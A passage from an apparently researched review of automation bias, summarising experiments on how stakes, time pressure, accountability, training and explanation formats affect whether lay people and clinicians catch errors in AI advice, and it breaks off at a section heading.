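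Few everyday settings provide feedback like this. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash may never find out what the rash was, and a false citation looks like a real one until someone searches for it. Coding comes closest, because errors can make the program fail when it runs. Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they received, even with immediate feedback and a reward for every correct answer.

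### Time pressure

Study 2 in the same series tested time pressure, which is common to many professional settings. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they wanted. The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a limit). It also did not make those who consulted the chatbot follow more of its wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6%).

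The time limit did lower accuracy, whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. Without a chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Some of the drop occurred because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as errors.

The half-minute time limit seems to have mainly affected whether people who doubted the chatbot's answer could work out a better one. In an analysis of all three experiments, the share of cases in which people rejected wrong advice and found the right answer fell by about 12 percentage points under the limit, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected wrong advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%.

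Haduong and Smith found that a time limit can worsen people's decisions even when it leaves them enough time. Their participants took about 30 seconds per review under the basic rule, so a 30-second limit should have had little effect. Instead, they rushed, averaging 20 seconds, and were less accurate. They also accepted less of the correct advice and more of the incorrect advice. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

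### Having to answer for a decision

Professionals may have to explain a decision to a colleague, a client or a court, though they seldom lose money over a single one. In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and their colleagues studied whether this kind of pressure reduces automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants flew simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was working correctly, and made fewer omission and commission errors.

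This result compares people who felt accountable with people who did not, and experimenters cannot randomly assign that feeling. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, present accountability as a way to reduce the bias, but they also report results by how accountable people felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling less conscientious pilots that they are accountable would not necessarily make them check more.

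In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues experimentally manipulated accountability among pilots trained on highly automated cockpits and found no significant effect on performance. When they looked back at the data, however, they found that pilots who reported an inner sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors.

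One possible reason is that the manipulation was too weak. Airline pilots already answer to their employer, regulators and passengers, and an experimenter's request for an explanation is minor by comparison. Accountability may also work only when people feel accountable, or it may have no effect, and careful people may simply tend to feel more accountable. The results fit all three explanations. If the first is right, extra accountability should have more effect on people who have little to begin with, such as students or home users.

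The evidence from students is more encouraging. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance and commission errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were accountable for their performance.

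What people are accountable for may matter as much as whether they are accountable at all. People accountable for accuracy must work out for themselves that checking the aid is the way to achieve it. People accountable for how they use the aid know that someone may ask whether they checked it, which should lead more directly to verification. In the 1996 experiments, feeling accountable in this way was associated with more checking. This kind of accountability could also encourage checks that look diligent but are unlikely to find errors.

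It also matters whom people answer to. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier studies the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room, which few workplaces can reproduce. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

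The two groups shared different amounts and ended with different scores, even with no authority figure present. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not measure whether people checked anything. The second group also had reason to think the game did not matter, so accountability was not the only difference between the groups.

Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make matters worse. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed the wider research on judgement and proposed a framework for predicting which will happen. An earlier review, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to account for their decision, and when they did not know who the audience would be.

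Most professionals know the people they answer to well. A doctor whose hospital has just paid for a diagnostic tool may find it easier to defend following the tool than overruling it. If so, accountability could increase overreliance, although none of these automation experiments tested this.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments on money differ in whether a careful person could have found the AI's errors, and in what the reward depended on.

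| Experiment | Could a careful person find the error? | What the reward depended on | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Yes, by tracing the route | Each maze | Less overreliance |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Often, by working through the puzzle | Each puzzle, with feedback | Twice as much rejection of wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, film details | Only by remembering the film or looking it up | Each question, with a penalty | Less use of the AI and a small gain in accuracy |
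| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | Hardly ever | Each review, with a penalty | Longer deliberation and little change in accuracy |
| Johnson, invented creatures | Sometimes, by counting symptoms | Accuracy over the whole task | Longer deliberation and more overreliance |

Raising the stakes helped most when people could catch the AI's mistakes by checking, as the cost-benefit model predicts. Suppose the AI in the maze task is wrong one time in five, and tracing the route always exposes the mistake. A check is then worth 0.2 cents to someone earning one cent per maze and 10 cents to someone earning 50. Tracing takes half a minute, which may well be worthwhile for 10 cents but is not for 0.2 cents.

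In the hotel-review task, people who try their best are right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they guess. Those five extra percentage points are worth 2.5 cents per review under the basic rule, and the 80-cent penalty raises this only to 6.5 cents. People worked harder for the extra money, but they could learn little about who had written a review by rereading it.

People relied more on the AI in harder mazes if they saw only its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that reliance depends on how the effort of checking compares with the effort of doing the task unaided. In their first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the AI's route made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check. It reduced overreliance on harder ones, where following a highlighted route took much less effort than finding one. *The Checking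 Problem* says that checking work that depends on judgement takes as much effort as doing it. If so, the stakes have to be high enough to justify doing the whole job again.

The form of the reward also affects how much incentive it gives for each decision. In Johnson's experiment, the bonus depended on overall accuracy. If it rose linearly between each group's two thresholds, each extra correct diagnosis was worth 75p to someone in the raised-stakes group whose accuracy was between 75% and 90%, and nothing to someone below 75%. In the low-stakes group, each was worth 25p to someone between 60% and 75%.

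The AI was right about 70% of the creatures. A participant with the same accuracy would have earned 25p more by correcting one more error in the low-stakes group, but nothing more in the raised-stakes group. Participants did not know their running score, so they could not have reasoned this precisely. But anyone in the raised-stakes group who thought they could not reach 90%, or even 75%, had less reason to question the AI on any one case, even though more money was at risk overall. A reward for each decision avoids this problem, and Johnson lists the overall bonus among the study's limitations.

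This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. The five experiments also differed in sample size, how often the AI was wrong and whether people could decline to answer. A proper test would vary both the stakes and the ease of checking within one experiment, and measure whether raising the stakes helps more when checking is easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both in the fourth maze experiment but analysed them separately.

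### How far a small bonus resembles a clinic

The stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with those of a medical error, though some of the sums are large relative to what participants earned. Ten cents per question is a substantial reward in a task that pays 30p for taking part. The experiments can show whether people respond to a change in stakes and in which direction, but not how large the response would be if a patient's health were at risk. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether larger stakes, or a threat to reputation, would make people with an AI more cautious, closer to the level of people without one.

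Another difference is that participants who accepted a wrong answer lost their own money, while a doctor's mistake mostly harms the patient. Johnson tried to capture this with a life-threatening disease, but participants knew that a creature made of blocks would not really die. Research on accountability comes closer to a doctor's position, although Wilkins notes that most such experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. The feeling of being watched may last through a half-hour simulation but fade over months on a ward.

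Errors are also far more common in the laboratory. The AI was wrong about 30% of Johnson's creatures, half of the hotel reviews and nearly all of the film questions. Frequent errors give participants many chances to catch one and, if they receive feedback, to learn that the AI is unreliable. A doctor using an accurate tool might encounter an error once in a hundred cases, and the research on rare targets suggests that the doctor would miss a larger share of those errors. The laboratory's high error rates therefore probably make checking look more effective than it would be in a clinic.

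A radiologist reading a real scan, however, has a much better chance of finding an error than an online worker who learned to diagnose block creatures a few minutes earlier. Stakes seem to help most when people can find the error, so they might improve a specialist's decisions more than they improved those of Johnson's participants. Only experiments with real clinicians can establish this. The laboratory participants are more like members of the public with health questions, who also have little training and bear the loss personally.

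Clinics also combine pressures that these experiments applied separately. Haduong and Smith's participants faced a penalty for errors or a time limit, but never both, and Shaw and Nave tested the time limit and the rewards on different people. A doctor with a full waiting room has a strong reason to check the AI's output and very little time to do it. If time pressure mostly prevents people from acting on their doubts, as the puzzle experiment suggests, raising the stakes could make that doctor doubt the AI more without correcting many more errors.

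## Experiments with clinicians

Radiologists' expertise and habit of careful work may help them catch an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

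| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the more experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

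These figures compare ratings made with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, but don't include ratings made without a suggestion. The radiologists got about a fifth of the ratings wrong even when the suggestion was correct, so they would presumably also have misrated some of the mammograms that came with incorrect suggestions if they had seen no suggestion.

### Reading an image again

A smaller experiment, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of AI-assisted diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, does include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the typical reader detected 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Many of the omission errors made with the AI involved cancers that the readers could find on their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical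 Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites the same pattern from older detection software, whose incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eye movements. The AI changed how readers looked at an image only when its prompts were wrong, so they may have missed some cancers because they searched the image less well rather than because they misjudged what they saw.

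To check an AI's reading of an image, a radiologist mostly has to look at the same image again. If the AI has marked a spot, the radiologist can quickly inspect it. If the AI has marked nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if the AI were not there, which saves no time. The time a check takes therefore depends on the kind of error as well as the task, and missed findings take longer to catch than false alarms.

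Radiologists may defer to human experts about as much as they defer to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Incorrect AI advice could still affect more readings, because a colleague doesn't comment on every image.

### Comparing an output with a written record

Some AI outputs are easier to check because the reader has the facts in writing. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). The residents read the patient's history, a description of the scan, and an AI's estimate of the cancer risk with a short interpretation, but saw no images. Each case had two versions, one with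 a risk estimate that fitted the findings and one with a risk 33 to 80 percentage points away from that estimate. Each resident saw one version of each case, and about half of the estimates were wrong.

Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. For cancers that the AI rated too low, the junior residents' score fell from 92% to 48%, while the senior residents' score did not fall. Each percentage for these cancers is based on only 25 answers, but the gap between the junior and senior residents is too large to attribute to chance.

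Given a correct AI estimate for a cancer, the junior residents chose the right next step 92% of the time but put the finding in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time. This suggests that some of them based the decision on the estimate without understanding the findings well enough to reach it themselves.

The residents did, however, have less confidence in the wrong estimates. Atman and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each estimate from one to five. The junior residents' median rating dropped from four for right estimates to three for wrong ones, while the senior residents' dropped from five to one. Even when residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS group in cases with a wrong estimate, 19.4% of their decisions about what to do next followed the AI.

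Surprisingly, residents with four or five years' training resisted the AI almost completely, while Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists did not. The form of the cases probably explains much of the difference, because the residents did not have to find or interpret anything on an image. If a report describes an irregular mass with spiky edges, a trained reader can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. The wrong estimates were also far off, and nobody limited or supervised the residents' time on the online form. Atman and colleagues warn against applying their results to tools that work directly on images.

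Primary care doctors did much worse on another task with everything in writing. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 of them reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, editing each as they saw fit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
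- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 practising physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. Ordinary professional experience was therefore not enough to ensure that they caught the errors. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

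Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without editing them. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. This is close to "looking but not seeing", and it means that a hospital could not use the number of edits to measure how well its doctors check drafts.

The medication name would have taken seconds to look up, so even a quick check does not help much if nothing prompts the doctor to make it. The errors about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were omissions. A reply about stomach viruses may contain no false sentence, so the doctor has to realise from the patient's message that the important advice is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, also suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

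More encouragingly, the same review reports that human checking of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, removing about seven out of eight. Clinicians who read a note of their own consultation can compare it with their memory, and they would expect to find errors when errors are this common. The doctors in the message simulation had neither advantage. Thorough review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, which would take a doctor who sees 20 patients a day an hour and a half.

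### Testing a chain of reasoning

Doctors who want to check a diagnosis often have no record that contains the answer, so they have to weigh it against the alternatives themselves.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind of check in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources if they wished. Half the physicians had unaltered recommendations, and the others had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration on Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

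Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

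These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the advice in the flawed set was sound. If physicians did as well on the sound half as the other group did overall, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The share of errors they caught may be lower, because anyone who never opened a recommendation avoided its error without noticing it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

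All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Errors in the output still influenced them, but the course may have reduced the effect. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The main results also do not separate senior physicians from junior ones, so they do not show whether experience made a difference.

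Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test these explanations. But a doctor who can evaluate a diagnosis only by working it out again will have trouble telling when a more accurate adviser is right or wrong. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

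Clinicians may miss errors partly because of how they read long answers. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked on complex cases. When they used a chatbot, they tended to scan the response for a single detail that confirmed their view and then move on. A wrong diagnosis can easily contain such a detail, since it usually fits some of the symptoms. The clinicians criticised the AI's reasoning more when they saw it laid out visually. Timing may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians became more deferential when they saw an AI's explanation before forming their own opinion.

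Doctors do better when they are shown which AI answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without this information.

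In terms of the cost-benefit model, the traffic light gave physicians an estimate of the error rate (p) for each case, so they could focus their effort where it was most likely to help. The improvement suggests that physicians can catch some of the errors they otherwise miss. However, some physicians may simply have followed the light, which would mean they were relying on four AIs instead of one.

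### Whether the experiments exaggerate the problem

Sánchez points out that the suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The same objection applies to the other experiments with planted errors. For comparison, *Beyond human ears*, an article on AI tools that write up consultations, mentions studies with hallucination rates of around 1–3%, although the rate varies a lot with how researchers define a hallucination.

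| Experiment | Outputs with an error | How to check | Result when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Read the image again | 20–46% of ratings correct, depending on experience |
| Breast-imaging cases | About half | Compare the estimate with the written findings | Right next step in 45% of cases for junior residents and 89% for senior ones |
| Patient messages | 4 of 18 | Compare the draft with the patient's message, or look up a fact | About a third of errors caught |
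| Diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 | Work through the diagnosis | Right first choice in roughly 62% of cases (estimated above) |

The objection is right about how many errors would reach patients. In the message simulation, 4 of 18 drafts contained an error and doctors missed two-thirds of those, so about 15% of all replies went out with a serious error. If only 2% of drafts had contained an error, at most 2% of replies could have gone out with one, even if the doctors had approved every draft unread.

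But a hospital that relies on its doctors as a safeguard also needs to know what share of the errors they catch, and there is no reason to expect that share to rise as errors become rarer. Biro and colleagues suspect that it falls, because the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant when most of the drafts were sound. They did not vary the number of errors, so this is only a possible explanation. Comparing the tasks in the table can't test it either, because they differ in too many other ways.

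The best evidence that clinicians are more likely to miss what is rare is still Evans and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists missed far more cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare, than in the laboratory, where it was more common. The experiment did not involve AI, and cancers that an AI overlooks are even rarer than cancers overall. If six in every thousand women screened have cancer and the AI fails to flag one cancer in ten, a radiologist would encounter an unflagged cancer about once in 1,700 examinations.

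Errors were much more common in these experiments than in practice, which may have made participants more alert, as in the laboratory experiments on stakes. The experiments could then overstate the share of errors that clinicians catch in practice. Testing this would require giving clinicians the same task with different error rates, which none of the four experiments did.

The effect of having no real consequences is harder to assess. A doctor may well read a draft more carefully if a missed error would leave a real child untreated. If the laboratory results on stakes carry over to clinicians, the extra care should help most with errors that a little effort exposes, such as a wrong medication name, and least with a faint tumour that the AI did not mark. But real work also brings interruptions, fatigue and a queue of patients, which could make doctors less careful. The physicians in Pakistan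 had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no patients waiting.

These experiments also provide more evidence about training than about accountability. Atman and colleagues' residents answered anonymously, so nobody could ask them to justify a decision. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested that automation bias might decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammogram experiment did not test this. Clinicians who had to sign their names might have done better, or the extra pressure might have made no measurable difference, as with the airline pilots.

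One could also reply that patients may be better off with the AI even if clinicians rarely catch its errors. An experiment with planted errors is bound to show the AI at its worst. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when it is useful to clinicians, and that researchers should look beyond measures such as trust and reliance.

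Sánchez's review includes a much larger trial with a working system, the Swedish MASAI trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group, as they would have been if screening with AI had missed more cases.

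This is strong evidence that AI support can improve screening, so the sharp drop in accuracy among Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists is a poor guide to what happens to patients overall. But better screening is not evidence that the Swedish radiologists checked the AI closely, because radiologists could find more cancers with an AI and still overlook most of those it misses. Skitka's students similarly did better overall with an aid while missing the events it failed to flag.

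## Experiments with the public, and with clinicians on the same task

Clinicians often miss an AI's errors, and members of the public may miss even more. Testing this requires giving both groups the same advice about the same cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The figures below are from the December 2025 preprint of the paper, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

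However, the two groups had different tasks. The lay people read a short lesson on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians had to name the disease, one of 34 conditions, by entering three diagnoses with their best guess first. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison of people with more and less training.

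The AI was wrong about two of each lay person's photographs and, on average, 2.5 of each physician's. Everyone answered twice. Half answered alone and then with the AI's advice, while the other half saw the advice immediately and answered again after the software hid it. The advice always included the AI's verdict and a confidence level. Each person was randomly assigned to see these alone or with a heat map, similar photographs or a written explanation.

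### How lay people used the advice

The AI's advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Their accuracy rose on the photographs that the AI got right and fell by more, per photograph, on those it got wrong.

| Form of the advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence level | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
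| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, generated the written explanations. Another model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V had to justify them even when they were wrong. In one case the AI had mistaken a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a lay reader may not know that harmless moles can have it too.

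A wrong verdict lowered people's scores by 14.6 points even without an explanation, which accounts for most of the harm. The extra loss from written explanations, taken by itself, could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider among people who read the explanations, so the explanations probably made people follow the AI more.

Following the AI was a reasonable policy, since anyone who copied its verdict on every photograph would have scored 83%, well above the 75.8% that people averaged. People relied on the AI too little overall and too much on the two photographs where it was wrong, because they could not tell which ones those were.

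A developer who measured only average accuracy would probably choose the written explanations, which are best on average but also leave people most vulnerable to the AI's errors. The table's figures imply that written explanations beat the verdict alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, if people respond to a less accurate AI in the same way.

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from harmless moles, which people classified correctly 11.1 percentage points more often with the AI. Their recognition of melanoma did not detectably improve. The advice therefore mainly prevented false alarms, which might have led to unnecessary appointments. It did little to reduce missed cancers, which could be fatal.

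### Whether the physicians resisted the errors

The physicians' first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the photographs without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever form it took. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it.

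The main problem is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. If, working alone, they would have correctly diagnosed 11.5% of the photographs that came with wrong advice, the half who answered alone first would have made only about 20 correct diagnoses in total that the AI could have led them to abandon. A similar estimate for the lay people gives more than 400.

Accuracy also can't reveal most of the deference that may have occurred among physicians. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis gets the same score. Lay people had only two options, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up the right one. The same willingness to follow the AI would therefore have shown up clearly in lay people's accuracy but hardly at all in physicians'.

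The physicians also resisted good advice. The AI was right about roughly 79% of their photographs, but they put the right diagnosis first for only 33%, so they ranked the AI's diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where it was correct. They were more willing to include it than to rank it first. About 60% of their lists of three contained the right diagnosis, up from 16% without the AI. Many of them probably kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it.

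In a clinic, that could be a sensible way to use an uncertain suggestion, because the physician could then order a test to decide between the candidates. But it is not the same as telling good advice from bad. Physicians would have been right more than twice as often if they had simply copied the AI.

The physicians gained 25.8 points from the verdict alone and 17.7 from the written explanations, whereas lay people gained more from the explanations. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the verdict alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without the AI. An explanation may give experts something to test, even if it doesn't improve their diagnoses.

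The medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among those who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

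This is the study's best evidence that training protects people, because both groups did the same task. But the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any photograph correctly would still have about a three-in-four chance of being classed as deferential. Part of the gap between students and physicians may arise because physicians recognise more diseases.

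The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). People who are worse at the task are more likely to get both of those photographs wrong, even without the AI's influence.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. That finding comes from this study, as does a similar one for lay people, but the preprint's evidence for both is weaker than Columbia's account implies. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's answer came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read written explanations. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment, and the order made no detectable difference to either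 group's final accuracy.

The order of diagnosis and advice still matters for interpreting the physicians' apparent resistance, because Xu and colleagues found it among those who had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Many clinical tools do not require that commitment. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, who often followed wrong suggestions, saw each suggestion together with the mammogram. That may be one reason the two studies disagree, though the radiologists also started with much higher accuracy, so theirs could fall further.

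If committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does help clinicians catch its errors, that protection depends on how a hospital sets up its software as well as on who uses it. The same physician might catch an error when the AI gives a second opinion but miss it when the AI's diagnosis is on the screen from the start.

### When the user has to describe the problem

In the skin study, the AI received the photograph automatically. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide what to tell it, and a poor description can lead to a poor answer.

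Blanchard and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios with a language model's help. Participants had to identify a relevant condition and choose an appropriate course of action. They did both less well than the models alone, and no better than people who used the resources they would normally use.

The experiment did not measure checking, so this result does not show that the public checks AI outputs badly. Users may have left out an important symptom, which led the model to give a bad answer. They may have picked the wrong condition from several the model listed, or received the right answer and rejected it. More scrutiny could help in the first case, but in the last, misplaced scrutiny would have caused the harm.

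Bean and colleagues' result suggests a change in how to apply the cost-benefit model. The error rate (p) depends partly on the person asking, so an AI model's score when researchers test it alone may be a poor guide to how often it will mislead someone who describes a rash vaguely.

### Choosing a car

An experiment on a much lower-stakes task shows how the wording of a question can determine whether someone encounters an error, and it also recorded what people did next. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 online workers to choose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length. Some workers used an ordinary search engine, which returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

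People with the GPT-3.5 tool averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% and 92%). The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 47% of people with the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

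All 51 people with the tool chose the car that its answers favoured. Twenty-seven received a wrong answer, and none of them asked again to check it. The other 24 chose correctly because the tool gave them accurate information. Among those who made a single query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had usually reworded it. Everyone who made four or more queries received accurate answers and so avoided the error without knowing it was there.

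Afterwards, people who used the tool and people who used the search engine gave their results equal ratings for reliability, but the tool's users liked using it much more. A company that relied on user ratings would have missed the problem.

Everyone earned a flat $4, and an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), specifies that there were no performance bonuses, so not checking might have been a sensible way to save effort. The people with the search engine had no more to gain from a correct answer, but they did the extra work because they had to open pages and find the measurements before they could compare the cars. With the GPT-3.5 tool, that work was optional.

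In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether people would check figures marked as doubtful. They asked 120 people to choose between the cars in each of three pairs, using a tool built on GPT-3, an older model. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable ones in green. On the third pair, where the first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours.

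Among people who saw plain text, 19 began with a single question comparing both cars, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up on either the second or the third pair. In the groups that saw highlighted text, 5 of 24 people who began the same way followed up on the second pair, where the answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. The highlighting therefore increased checking mostly where it was needed, whereas a general rise in suspicion would have increased it on both pairs.

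The highlighting mainly showed people where an error was likely, without changing what they stood to lose or making a second query easier. About half of them were then willing to check for no extra pay, which suggests that the others in the study did not check because they did not suspect an error, not because they did not care. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, by contrast, money raised the stakes but left people almost as confident in the AI's wrong answers as before.

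However, the experiment made checking unusually effective. Spatharioti and colleagues supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first about the third pair, so people who asked again generally got the right figures. In ordinary use, the same model might repeat its mistake. The researchers also chose a case where the wrong figures came with low confidence, but a model can also give wrong figures with high confidence. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

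### What changes along with expertise

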